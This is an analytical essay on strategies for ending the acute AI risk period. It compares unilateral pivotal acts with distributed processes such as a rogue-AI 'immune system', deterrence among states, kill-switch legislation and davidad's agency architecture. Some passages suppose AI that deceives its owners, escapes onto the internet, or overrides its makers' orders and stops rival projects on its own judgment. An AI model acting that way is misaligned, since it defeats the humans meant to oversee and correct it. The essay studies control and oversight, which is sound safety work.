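John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that the world would ban dangerous AI, because it has not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more contagious or more deadly. People know what a plague looks like, scientists have shown what the research can do, and there are many ideas for regulating it. He argued that a ban on dangerous AI should be harder, because the dangers are less obvious and the profits much larger. About a year later, Wentworth wrote that events had counted somewhat against his argument. He still didn't expect a ban on AI capabilities research, but governments had moved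 slightly closer to one.

### Who should do the stopping

In the last part of the post, Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, in case an AGI leaks onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. He prefers weapons aimed at hardware to explosives or brainwashing campaigns, which would do far more damage to everything else. But he rejects the idea that the teams developing AGI should be the ones planning to build these weapons.

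Part of his reason is that invading other people's property is dangerous, and more so with an AGI that may be deceiving its owners or may be misaligned in ways they do not understand. The rest is that even planning such an act is dangerous. If one AGI company plans to disable the others, people at the others will see the race as one that only the winner survives. They will also fear being injured if an attack on their machines goes wrong. Both fears make people desperate and therefore more willing to take risks.

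Yudkowsky replied under the post that getting humanity to build such emergency weapons sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He suggested that Critch first try to get gain-of-function research banned, which should be much easier. This objection applies to Critch's positive proposal but not to his claim that a laboratory does harm by planning a pivotal act.

### Replies to Critch

Wentworth's main criticism was that Critch listed problems with aiming for a unilateral act without considering whether they were worse than the difficulty of getting the major governments to carry out an effective act together. Wentworth thought a single project was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for how others would react. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act separately from the intentions leading up to it.

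Some invented figures show where they disagree. Suppose that without any planned act the world has a 20% chance of reaching safety. A project then plans an act that has a 2% chance of working, and the fear this spreads reduces everyone else's chances by a quarter, to 15%. The overall chance is now 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.15, or about 17%, so the plan has made safety less likely. If the chance without the plan were only 1%, the same proportional damage would leave an overall chance of about 2.7%, so the plan would help. The fear removes five percentage points in the first case but only a quarter of a point in the second, while the act adds about two points in each.

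Wentworth's reply therefore addresses harm before the act by claiming that the alternatives are nearly hopeless. He gives reasons for that claim but not for the figure of "several orders of magnitude". Critch would have to show that the alternatives are good enough to be worth protecting.

Another commenter doubted that the intention adds much to the race, because AI developers already have more than enough reasons to hurry. This objection also stays within Critch's own framing. If it is true, the damage in the example is much smaller than a quarter. But the objection applies only to racing. Companies that would race anyway may still behave worse if they expect a physical attack, and the effects inside the laboratory remain.

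The same commenter argued that a laboratory might not get to choose whether its AGI performs a pivotal act. An aligned AGI needs a general tendency to avoid causing or permitting terrible side effects, and it is hard to see how a system with that tendency could knowingly let another project end the world. It might stop the other project whatever its makers had intended. Rival laboratories can work this out too, so they may fear any project close to building an aligned AGI, and renouncing pivotal acts would earn a laboratory less trust than Critch hopes. By similar reasoning, an aligned AGI might refuse a reckless order from its owners. That would offer protection once the system existed, but it would not prevent the fear and haste in the years before.

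One commenter suggested that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but that good people who unexpectedly find they have the power to stop all dangerous projects should use it. The commenter thought this norm need not speed up the race, because people who care about humanity would be equally content for any other such person to get there first. Nor would a company need to hire people to carry out sabotage. But if everyone knew of the norm, much of the fear would return, because each laboratory would have to expect an attack from whichever one came first and guess whether its leaders were good.

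Some readers worried about stigmatizing discussion of pivotal acts. One thought that Critch's post was itself harmful because it drew attention to these intentions in a very negative light, making outsiders more suspicious. The reader argued that people need neutral words for discussing unpleasant options, since they may conclude that one is worth exploring. If an act proved necessary, a community that had made the subject shameful would be badly prepared for it. This is a fair point about the harm of condemning pivotal acts, but it also partly supports Critch's case, since publicity is harmful here only because other people react badly when they learn of such plans.

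### Whether any leading laboratory plans such an act

Critch took comfort in believing that the leading companies did not share the view he was attacking. In April 2022 he named OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June he wrote more generally that no currently successful AGI laboratory was oriented towards carrying out pivotal acts, "at least not all on their own". He seems to have based this mainly on his conversations with research groups. The clearest published version of the plan came from MIRI, which was not one of the leading developers.

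The companies' later safety policies fit his statement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists twelve frameworks, each describing how a company will manage severe risks from its own models.

But this is weak support. A company would not put a plan against competitors in a framework for managing its own models, and it would have strong reasons to hide such a plan. Critch's remark about staff turnover suggests that former employees' reports are better evidence than what companies publish, because many employees would have to know about a serious plan and some of them would later work elsewhere. Even those reports would show only what a company intends now. A company with no plan today could still get ahead in the race and decide that it had to act.

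### The unilateralist's curse

One of Critch's readers agreed that a team might act before it was sure its AI was aligned, but saw this as an ordinary tradeoff between the risk of acting now and the risk that somebody else builds an unaligned AI if the team waits. The reader asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased in judging this tradeoff.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that acting alone can lead to bad results even when nobody is biased. They consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any one of whom can take some step without the others. Each member estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful step is therefore taken if even one member, the most optimistic, mistakenly estimates its value as positive.

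If each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five actors and a 10% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten actors and the same chance of error each, it is about 65%.

The formula assumes that the actors' errors are independent. If five laboratories rely on the same arguments and would all make the same mistake together, the chance of a mistaken act stays at 10%. Laboratories whose staff read the same papers and move between employers probably make partly correlated errors. The number of actors is also uncertain. In Yudkowsky's scenario, very few have AGI when an act is possible, and the curse disappears if there is only one. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone is acting for the common good. Competition may make the risk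 higher than the formula suggests, because a laboratory that would profit from removing its rivals may be too easily convinced that it should.

Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. They can do this by sharing information, lowering their own estimates, or leaving the decision to the group. In one version of their model, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. The threshold for each person rises to 0.54 when there are two people and to 1 when there are four, where 1 is the typical size of an error. A laboratory that thinks a pivotal act is slightly better than waiting should therefore wait if others could also act and have chosen not to.

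Leaving the decision to a group raises the question of who belongs to it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a majority vote among everyone able to take the step can leave out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the step was a bad idea. Similarly, a vote among the laboratories with AGI would leave out those that had stopped developing it because they thought it was too dangerous, as well as almost everyone whose life was at stake.

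Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own principle: the world might have lost a good deal if people had always followed it. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession and defends unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the objection that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that in the past strong deference to authority may have held people back too much, so that the curse partly corrected for it.

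Neither side's examples transfer easily to pivotal acts. Thomas Austin caused an ecological disaster by releasing a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, but people survived it and could study it. A mistaken pivotal act might be the last mistake anyone makes, which is a reason for more caution than the historical average would suggest. Yudkowsky would answer that waiting can also be a last mistake.

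The curse also works in reverse. When a plan needs everyone's consent, one overly pessimistic member can block it, just as a single permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. If five states each have a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a good plan, the chance that at least one refuses is again 41%. This is a risk in any process that gives every participant a veto, but it is not an argument for single acts.

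### Sabotage by rival states

Critch was mostly concerned with how companies would react to a planned act. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states would respond with force. A state that tries to use AI to dominate the others can expect them to sabotage its project. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

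The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and endangers everyone if it loses control. Its rivals are worse off either way, so they have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and threatening to do so may be enough.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers this a possible default if sabotage is easy enough, and notes that countries have often sabotaged their rivals' military projects. It describes escalation from cyberattacks and the secret corruption of models to, in more extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or the supply chain for AI chips. Countries that fear such attacks might restrain their own developers to avoid provoking them.

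If this is right, a single project has to survive its rivals' attacks before it can carry out a pivotal act. A private laboratory could hardly do this without a state to defend it, and that protection would make the project look even more like a bid for dominance. The argument also partly weakens Critch's argument, because sincerely renouncing pivotal acts might reduce rivals' fear of a project but would not remove it. Rivals would still have a reason to attack any project close to superintelligence, because they would fear losing out if it succeeded and dying if it failed.

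Critics doubt that these threats would keep the peace. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a state can sabotage a rival's project in time only if it knows that the project exists and how far it has got. A state that underestimates the rival's progress acts too late, and one that overestimates it attacks a project that was no threat.

*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* argues that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. It also argues that the uncertainty surrounding MAIM makes miscalculation more likely, and that nuclear deterrence is a poor analogy for it.

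Visibility matters because deterrence depends on how likely rivals are to notice and stop a bid for dominance. Let G be what a state would gain from a successful bid, L what it would lose if its rivals sabotaged the bid, and q the chance that they notice and stop it. The bid is worth making if (1 − q) × G is greater than q × L, so deterrence works only if q is greater than G/(G + L). That means q must exceed 50% if the gain equals the loss, 90% if the gain is nine times the loss, and 99% if it is 99 times the loss. A state that expects superintelligence to give it permanent control of the world may regard the gain as larger still, and it has a strong reason to hide its project, which lowers q.

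The calculation leaves out the risk that a successful bid might also kill the state's own citizens. A government that took this risk seriously would value the gain much less and would be easier to deter. Deterrence would therefore work best against governments that already believed in the danger, which are also the ones that least need deterring.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that states therefore need measures to stabilise the situation. It is quite plausible that states would try to sabotage a bid for dominance, which is enough to make a single decisive act by a visible project much harder. The claim that their threats would reliably prevent such bids is stronger, and the problems of observation and miscalculation count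 mainly against this stronger claim.

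## How many actors could bring about a pivotal outcome

A project that tries to end the acute risk period alone may face sabotage from rivals before it can act. Critch proposes dividing the work among many states and companies instead, so that none of them seems to be taking over the world. His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is the "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with devices that physically shut down equipment running a rogue AI.

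Critch assumes that this outcome would be pivotal, so the example can illustrate what a pivotal process would require of its participants, but it is not evidence that the finished system would keep anyone safe.

### The parts of the system

Besides people to design, build and install the pulse emitters, a working system would need someone to detect the rogue AI, someone with the authority to fire, and a way for people whose equipment it destroys by mistake to complain and get it replaced. The table completes the example along these lines. Most of its entries are plausible guesses, not part of Critch's proposal.

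| Part | Who would act | Why they might agree | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing networks and devices | Software and hardware makers, network and satellite operators | It also protects their customers from ordinary criminals | Their products stay open to attack |
| Designing emitters | Research institutes, defence contractors | Government contracts | Another contractor takes over, with some delay |
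| Manufacturing emitters | Factories in several countries | Orders and jobs | Other factories fill the orders, at a higher cost |
| Installation | Each government, on its own territory | Protection at home, and a promise that neighbours will do the same | A rogue AI can run undisturbed there |
| Detection | Data-centre and network operators, security agencies | Legal duties, fear of liability | The system has blind spots |
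| Authority to trigger | A national official, a court or an international panel | Governments would rather decide for themselves than have others decide for them | Nobody answers an alarm, or another state answers it by force |
| Appeal and repair | Courts, insurers, equipment suppliers | Fees, and public pressure to compensate victims | Owners resist installation or shield their equipment |

Some of these refusals matter much more than others. A contractor that declines to design an emitter delays the programme by a few months, but if a government declines to install any, no other participant can fill the gap without crossing a border. In NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, Helen Toner, the former board member, makes the related point that AI systems can run on computing power outside US jurisdiction. She expects layers of emergency overrides to help with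 some problems, but doesn't expect any single switch to solve them all.

Better security should be the easiest part to agree on. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers build systems to be secure from the start. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that if people could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, they would also be safe from a criminal, a hostile state or a single company using an obedient one. People who disagree about which of these dangers is worst could then support the same measures. This would help a process, which needs many supporters, but it is very uncertain whether people could stop a superintelligence that reliably.

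The authority to trigger a shutdown is probably the hardest part to share. Shutdown is simple on a small scale. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that within one building or data centre it could mean pulling a plug. But shutting down one company's models leaves other companies' models running, and the software that turns a model into an agent can switch to another model if the first becomes unavailable. A program that has spread to many machines is even harder to stop. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, says in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that people would have to stop all its copies simultaneously, device by device. Whoever gives the order therefore needs power over machines with many different owners.

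In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to halt their systems. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security shut systems off when necessary, but it had stalled by September, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026). That month, the Senate also blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate "emergency button" bill, as ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports. Even within one firm, it may be unclear who decides. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the question of whether the software's vendor or the customer's chief information officer should press the button.

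If nobody has agreed on how to respond before a rogue AI appears, a powerful state may act alone. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three measures that one state could in principle carry out quickly: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and the use of specialised AI tools against the rogue system. A distributed network could make single acts on such a large scale unnecessary, but only if its members had built it and agreed on when to use it beforehand.

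They would also have to agree on what had happened. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They found that they needed to establish who or what was behind the attack to shape the international response. A government whose neighbour wants to fire an emitter near the border will also want proof of who or what is behind an attack.

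Appeal and repair affect whether owners accept the system. Papernot expects that as businesses and institutions come to depend on AI, cutting off its computing power will also stop legitimate work, at an "enormous" cost. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, quoted by ITPro, warns that using a switch too aggressively or without clear standards could cause economic harm. An owner who can expect a fast hearing and a replacement has less reason to oppose the installation.

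### Critch's two claims

Critch thinks a distributed process is safer than a single act because it can change the world piece by piece instead of all at once. If an emitter misfires in the first city that installs one, engineers can correct the design before other cities follow. Some pieces are also useful on their own. In the row of timber houses, a brick party wall protects the houses on either side even if nobody else builds one, and a company benefits from securing its own network even if others don't. Emitters are less useful on their own, because emitters that cover half the world may only lead a rogue AI to run in the other half.

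He also thinks a process is easier because it would not repeatedly raise alarm about people who want to change the whole world unilaterally, and no laboratory would need a staff of developers who, in Wentworth's phrase, think like "villains". This would avoid much of the fear and distrust that Critch expects from planning a single act. For example, a technician who installs an emitter under her own country's laws is doing an ordinary government job.

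But Critch concedes that getting an outcome through many actors is usually harder, and that this one would involve "a ton of coordination problems". He doesn't predict that humanity will solve them. His claim that this route is easier can still hold if the process avoids more difficulty from resistance than it adds through coordination. Critch evidently believes it does, though he estimates neither.

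Critch's argument about staff also works only for countries that join willingly. If the system has to cover countries that refuse, somebody must be prepared to enter or threaten them, and that person needs much the same attitude as the developers he wants to avoid hiring.

### How secure, and who decides

Yudkowsky answered with a series of questions, starting with what "way more secure" meant. He asked whether superhuman AI systems would have rewritten the world's software so that nobody could hack it, even by exploiting faults in the hardware. His example was Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses parts of a computer's memory to change data in neighbouring parts. Such attacks undermine proofs that software is secure, because those proofs assume that the hardware behaves as it should.

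A commenter who works on hardware and software systems thought this made security sound more hopeless than it is. To use Rowhammer, an attacker needs to know the exact hardware and software, run code on the target, and keep it running continuously for minutes to days. The commenter knew of dozens of times researchers had reproduced the attack in eight years, but of no case outside research. Without superhuman AI, engineers can already build systems that are practically impossible to hack remotely, by making the code unchangeable, rejecting unexpected messages and having several computers check each other.

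This is a good answer for a machine with a narrow task, such as a controller in a satellite. It is much less reassuring for the part of the immune system that has to recognise rogue AI, because it must examine activity its operators do not control. According to another commenter, operators with an imprecise detector can either act on slight suspicion and shut down huge numbers of harmless computers, or wait for strong evidence and miss rogue systems. If they want precision, the commenter argued, they must either get a very difficult task right and never revise it, or keep updating the detector, which gives attackers more opportunities to interfere.

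The first commenter agreed that the detector could fail without anyone hacking it, and doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite kind of behaviour.

Yudkowsky asked what would happen with countries that refuse monitoring, who would run the emitters, and how anyone could be sure that this "world global dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. In Critch's sketch, separate states install the emitters, so there is no world dictatorship, but he doesn't specify who decides to fire them. If each state decides for itself, a rogue AI may survive wherever a government is slow or negligent. A central body that decides for everyone would have power over most of the world's computers, making it the kind of single powerful actor that Critch wants to avoid.

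A planner could try to avoid this choice by making participation attractive, for example by letting only members trade in advanced chips. Countries that still refused would find it harder to run large AI systems. Such a restriction is milder than an invasion but still coercive, and a country with its own chip industry could ignore it.

One commenter summed up the dispute in terms of the Overton window. Critch claims that some ways to reach a pivotal outcome stay within it at every step, and Yudkowsky denies that the immune system is one of them. Yudkowsky seems to be right about this example, because devices that destroy computers in other people's buildings are outside mainstream politics, even though secure software is well within it. This doesn't show that every pivotal process has the same problem.

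### False alarms

If rogue systems are rare, most of the alarms from even a very accurate detector can be false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector watches a million systems, of which ten are rogue, and that it flags 90% of the rogue systems and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then flags nine rogue systems and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is correct.

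For half of all alarms to be true, the number of false alarms would have to fall to nine, which would require a false-alarm rate of about nine in a million. The internet also has far more than a million devices.

The commenter who replied to Yudkowsky about hardware suggested that people review every alarm before anyone acts on it. If the reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms but also 10% of the true ones, about ten false alarms and eight true ones would remain. More than half of the shutdowns would still be of harmless systems, and two of the ten rogue systems would escape shutdown.

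How bad this is depends on what a shutdown does. Ten companies that lose their connection for an hour can resume work afterwards, but an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment. The same commenter suspected that non-nuclear pulse weapons rely on explosive charges, in which case the "emitter" may be a missile. The commenter also asked what a system in the United States would do if it located a rogue AI in Russia or China, where responding to a false alarm could look like an act of war.

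A careful design would therefore start with reversible steps, and some tools for this already exist. IT Brew mentions Nvidia's Sentry, a hardware-level product launched in September 2026 that aims to monitor AI agents and quarantine those that leave their permitted boundaries. A company can use such a tool on its own machines without anyone else's permission, but it would do nothing about a rogue AI on equipment whose owner doesn't want to stop it.

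### Bensinger's worries

Bensinger welcomed the discussion of pivotal processes but objected to limiting the search to them. He guessed that something more like an act would be necessary, even if it was much less extreme than melting all GPUs. In his example, uploaded researchers like those in Arbital's scenario monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before any of them becomes dangerous. He also thought the problem was too hard for people to rule out options in advance. If a process turned out to be the option most likely to succeed, he would choose it.

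His other two worries are about processes themselves. Plans with many steps, layers and actors may hide the part that is supposed to save the world, making it harder to spot flaws or compare alternatives. And committees may slow down projects that would otherwise have succeeded.

The worry about delay is that a committee could make a careful AGI project less likely to cause a catastrophe without making a catastrophe less likely overall. If the committee delays the project, a careless rival may cause one instead. Bensinger's example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but he argues that the lack of tests did much more harm.

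In 2022, Bensinger favoured slowing the whole field. He objected to slowing the most careful project once it was building and aligning its AGI, because he expected some AGI to destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process came first. His objection therefore applies most strongly to a process that binds only the most careful developers. A rule that slowed all developers equally would not put careful developers behind the others, but it would need broad participation, which is hard to get.

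### Five steps that must all succeed

Bensinger's worry about complicated plans has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose a plan has five steps that must all succeed, and each independently has an 80% chance of success. The plan then has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of working. For the plan to have an 80% chance, each step would need a chance of almost 96%.

This applies to acts as well as processes. To burn all GPUs, a laboratory would have to align its AGI, keep the plan secret, build the machines to do it, reach every target and stop people from making more GPUs. That is also five steps, and nothing suggests that they are easier when one institution takes them all. The relevant number is how many things must go well, regardless of how many actors do them. Bensinger called complexity a matter of degree and a drawback to weigh against others, which seems right.

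Having many actors can even improve the odds if they can stand in for each other. Suppose two independent groups attempt each of the five steps, and one success is enough. The probability that both groups fail at a step is now 0.2², or 4%, so the plan works with a probability of 0.96⁵, or about 82%. Design and manufacture could benefit from this redundancy.

Installation is different, because nobody else can act for a government on its own territory. If 30 governments must all take part and each has a 95% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is about 21%. If the system still works with up to three governments missing, the chance of success rises to about 94%. Governments' decisions are not actually independent, however. Allies may follow each other, and a frightening accident could persuade many governments at once.

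### Different expectations about sudden change

Kulveit replied that the two sides start from different assumptions about continuity. He thinks people overlook gradual influences such as a process with an 80% chance of making 20% of AI developers per year take safety seriously. Under the definition that *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* defends, this process would probably be only one of many inputs, even though such measures can add up. Kulveit complained that people caricature ideas like this as needlessly complicated machines, but Bensinger rejected that charge.

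*Continuity Assumptions* illustrates the difference with two cliffs. One is a vertical step. The other looks the same from a distance but is a very steep slope. A slope gives governments some warning. With a vertical step, a process that depends on persuading people one after another will start too late, because governments get no warning.

Kulveit named a second source of disagreement, which is that people who think humanity is almost certain to die have little to lose from a risky act, while people who are somewhat more hopeful have more. Bensinger didn't accept this description, and compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock rather than a gamble taken because the odds are already terrible.

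He also said that his views did not come from a general belief in sudden change. He argued that AGI is an invention, that an invention starts working at a particular time, and that people will have to respond quickly if AGI is powerful and dangerous from then on. Kulveit answered that people who expect a sudden change in how AI systems work also tend to expect sudden jumps in ability and a sudden rescue. He suspected that a shared intuition had guided their search for arguments, but added that this did not make the arguments wrong.

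Bensinger's explanation for the pattern is at least as simple, since a sudden danger would call for a fast remedy. We can't learn from either explanation whether the danger will be sudden. Kulveit gave acts planned as pivotal acts about a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gave processes about the same chance of being how the future is saved, if it is saved.

Planners need to estimate how much time will pass between evidence that convinces most governments and the first system that can cause a catastrophe. If an immune system takes ten years to build and the evidence comes only two years before that system, the process will fail even if everyone is willing to take part. Participants can improve their chances by building the parts that are worth having anyway, such as secure software, before the evidence is conclusive.

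### The missing example

Another commenter thought that the debate should be about particular outcomes, because the general advantages of a process don't matter if no process leads to a safe world. The usual pivotal act has a clear result, which is that nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI. The commenter could not see how a process would achieve this, and doubted both that people could build the immune system and that it would be pivotal. Critch had asked readers to set aside the question of whether it would be pivotal, but a planner has to consider it.

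Another commenter on the post suggested that the process could end with nobody building an autonomous AGI, or with people building one only after solving alignment. A third commenter replied that such a process would have to succeed before anyone could carry out a pivotal act with an AGI. Once such an act was possible, the owners of an aligned AGI could ask it which route was better. This commenter thought a huge technical programme to solve alignment was much more likely to succeed than a pivotal process.

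The objection seems sound. A complete proposal would name an outcome, list the actors, and explain how the outcome would come about despite likely refusals. Critch's sketch outlines an outcome but does little of the rest. The US shutdown bills would supply one country's share of one part, and international agreements are an obvious way to supply other countries' shares. However, the objection also applies to pivotal acts. "Burn all GPUs" specifies the result but not how to achieve it safely.

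### When more actors reduce the risk

Whether a second actor makes a system safer depends on the rule that connects the two actors. Suppose two countries each use a detector like the one described earlier to watch the same million systems, and the detectors' errors are independent.

| Rule for shutting a system down | Harmless systems shut down | Rogue systems stopped, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| One country runs the only detector | About 1,000 | 9 |
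| Either country can act alone | About 2,000 | 9.9 |
| Both countries must agree | About 1 | 8.1 |

If either country can act alone, two detectors together catch almost every rogue system but produce twice as many false alarms as one. If both countries must agree, false alarms nearly disappear, but about two rogue systems escape. If both countries buy their detectors from the same supplier and the detectors make the same errors, the second adds almost nothing under either rule.

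Spreading the work is most likely to reduce risk when actors can replace each other, when each contribution is useful even if others fail, and when the outcome is still achievable if some actors refuse. It also requires enough time for the slowest essential participant to act. Irreversible measures should require approval from several parties who judge the evidence independently. Reversible ones, such as disconnecting a machine for an hour, can be left to whoever sees the problem first.

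Adding actors creates more points of failure when every actor is essential, when any one can cause irreversible harm alone, or when all rely on the same faulty component. Each country with emitters also adds control systems that attackers might take over and staff who might misuse the emitters. For the immune system, this suggests spreading the security work as widely as possible, but limiting the number of emitters and requiring more than one country's consent to fire them.

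## Using AI systems to help reach a pivotal outcome

Critch's immune system would take a great deal of human work, and planners may not have enough years to complete it. One response is to leave many people and institutions in charge but have AI systems do much of the work. Unlike Yudkowsky's plan, this does not put one developer in control of the decisive system. Critch's sketch does not include this AI labour, which becomes more useful as AI becomes more dangerous.

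In late 2022, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposed an answer to a question he had asked earlier. He wanted to know how people could best build an AI system that would help them "ethically end the acute risk period" and would not bring new catastrophic risks worse than the existing ones. (davidad is the name under which the researcher David Dalrymple writes.)

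He considers his answer a stop-gap. He would rather have AI systems that people could trust as virtuous agents, but fears that somebody will create AGI before anyone knows how to build such systems. In the meantime, he wants a defensive system that requires less insight into human values. In March 2024 he added a note calling the draft largely outdated and pointing to its successor, Safeguarded AI, his programme at the British research agency ARIA.

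### From a shared model to a bounded task

Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) that the name reflects the arrangement's resemblance to an international agency more than a single agent. The arrangement works in four steps.

1. *Agree on a model and on limits.* AI systems turn existing science into a formal model of the world, and people review it piece by piece. Other AI systems help the participants write down what must not happen. They also look for futures that respect every written limit but that people would still hate.
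2. *Search for a plan.* An AI system trains inside the model and produces several candidate plans. A program then works out how well each plan serves each participant, and picks one that nobody could improve on for themselves without making somebody else worse off.
3. *Check it.* Software tries to prove that the plan stays within the limits with high probability. The participants receive reports on the plan and on where the world is heading without it, and then decide together whether to go ahead.
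4. *Deploy it for bounded tasks.* A top-level system hands short jobs to narrower systems. Each system's reward turns negative after a set time, so it does best by finishing and stopping.

The limits are meant to be much simpler than a full account of human values. For example, someone who knows nothing about music can still protect an audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. davidad wants limits of this kind, which mostly stop an AI system from crossing boundaries such as the one around a person's body. He expects such a system could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because curing cancer means intervening inside the body.

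It is unclear how long such limits would keep people safe. davidad suggests that the founding coalition might let the top-level system run for some decades. But Kolly and Segerie report that he is optimistic about simple limits working for a few weeks, until somebody finds a better solution, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. A system that runs for only a few weeks has to produce something lasting, or the acute risk period will not have ended when it stops.

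davidad's plan depends on several hypotheses, including that people can model enough of the world, that simple limits are enough and that software can check the plans. He thinks that if any of them is false, people will find out before deployment and the project will be a flop instead of a catastrophe. This would be a large advantage over plans that must work the first time. It is plausible for the checking, since a missing proof is easy to notice. It is harder to believe for the model, because a danger that everyone left out would not show up in the checks.

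### Who acts, and who agrees

Kolly and Segerie say the participants would choose which "pivotal process" the system carries out, and give nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot as examples. In Critch's terms these look more like pivotal acts, because a single AI system would carry out what many parties had decided. A later review by one of them describes the plan as a way to perform a "true pivotal act" somewhat more ethically and democratically than others would.

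The agreement still matters because it answers part of Critch's objection. Members of the coalition would have less reason to fear the system than the rivals of a laboratory acting alone, though countries outside the coalition would have as much reason as before. Membership is therefore important. Kolly and Segerie list countries, religions, companies and future generations as possible participants but do not say how to weigh them. davidad mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives.

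He expects leaders to join if they believe that even the winner of an AI race might die from it, because a negotiated result would then be better for each of them than racing. He also thinks different companies are good at different parts of the architecture, so they could build it together, as countries built the International Space Station.

The coalition would, however, need a good deal of restraint before it had the system meant to make the world safe. Kolly and Segerie think that building the world model requires AI systems that can do more than write publishable machine-learning papers, and they expect AI systems to start improving themselves at about that level. The leading laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year while the work went on.

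Under their timetable, laboratories would make formal commitments by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium would be at work by 2029. About two years later, the reviewer found mixed progress. davidad had obtained $74 million over four years and well-known supporters, but nobody had published even a toy demonstration, such as a version for a simple video game. A later comment notes that ARIA has since called for proposals to build one in a video game. The reviewer now considered international coordination an even bigger obstacle than expected, and thought the plan would probably not be ready in time.

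### Three capacities and two feedback loops

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, starts from what a civilisation needs instead of from a particular design. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, separates the difficulty of the alignment problem, which nobody controls, from how well people respond to it. He focuses on three capacities:

- *Safety progress* is the ability to develop more capable AI systems safely.
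- *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development would be.
- *Capability restraint* is the ability to hold back when it would be too dangerous.

He compares them to what explorers would need in a dark cave where touching the slime on the walls releases poison gas: a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it with, and the patience to wait until it has gone before walking on.

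In Carlsmith's model, every developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful system it could build safely. Developers have to keep their frontier within their safety range. A commenter on his next essay objected that each developer has its own frontier and range, and that survival depends on every developer staying within its range. Carlsmith had already made much the same point. He answers that developers also share many things, such as published research, tests, norms and enforcement, which one developer can improve for all the others.

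The next essay, *AI for AI safety*, discusses how AI labour could strengthen each capacity. AI systems might do alignment research, or find and fix flaws in the world's software. They might design tests for dangerous abilities and forecast where a line of development leads. To support restraint, they could help negotiators find deals that suit both sides and help engineers build better ways to verify compliance. Carlsmith concedes that better negotiating tools may not help much if governments could already agree to a pause but lack the will.

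He describes the result as a race between two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help developers build still more capable ones. In the other, safe access to AI systems strengthens the three capacities, and the stronger capacities give people safe access to better systems. The second loop has to outpace the first or slow it down.

Safety research can fall behind capabilities research even if both use the same AI systems. Suppose, for illustration, that these systems do their share of any project ten times as fast as people, but people still have to do 30% of safety research themselves and only 5% of capabilities research. Safety research then speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or about 2.7, and capabilities research by a factor of 1/(0.05 + 0.095), or about 6.9. Even with infinitely fast AI systems, the factors would be only 3.3 and 20, so the share of work that people cannot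 delegate soon matters more than the quality of the AI.

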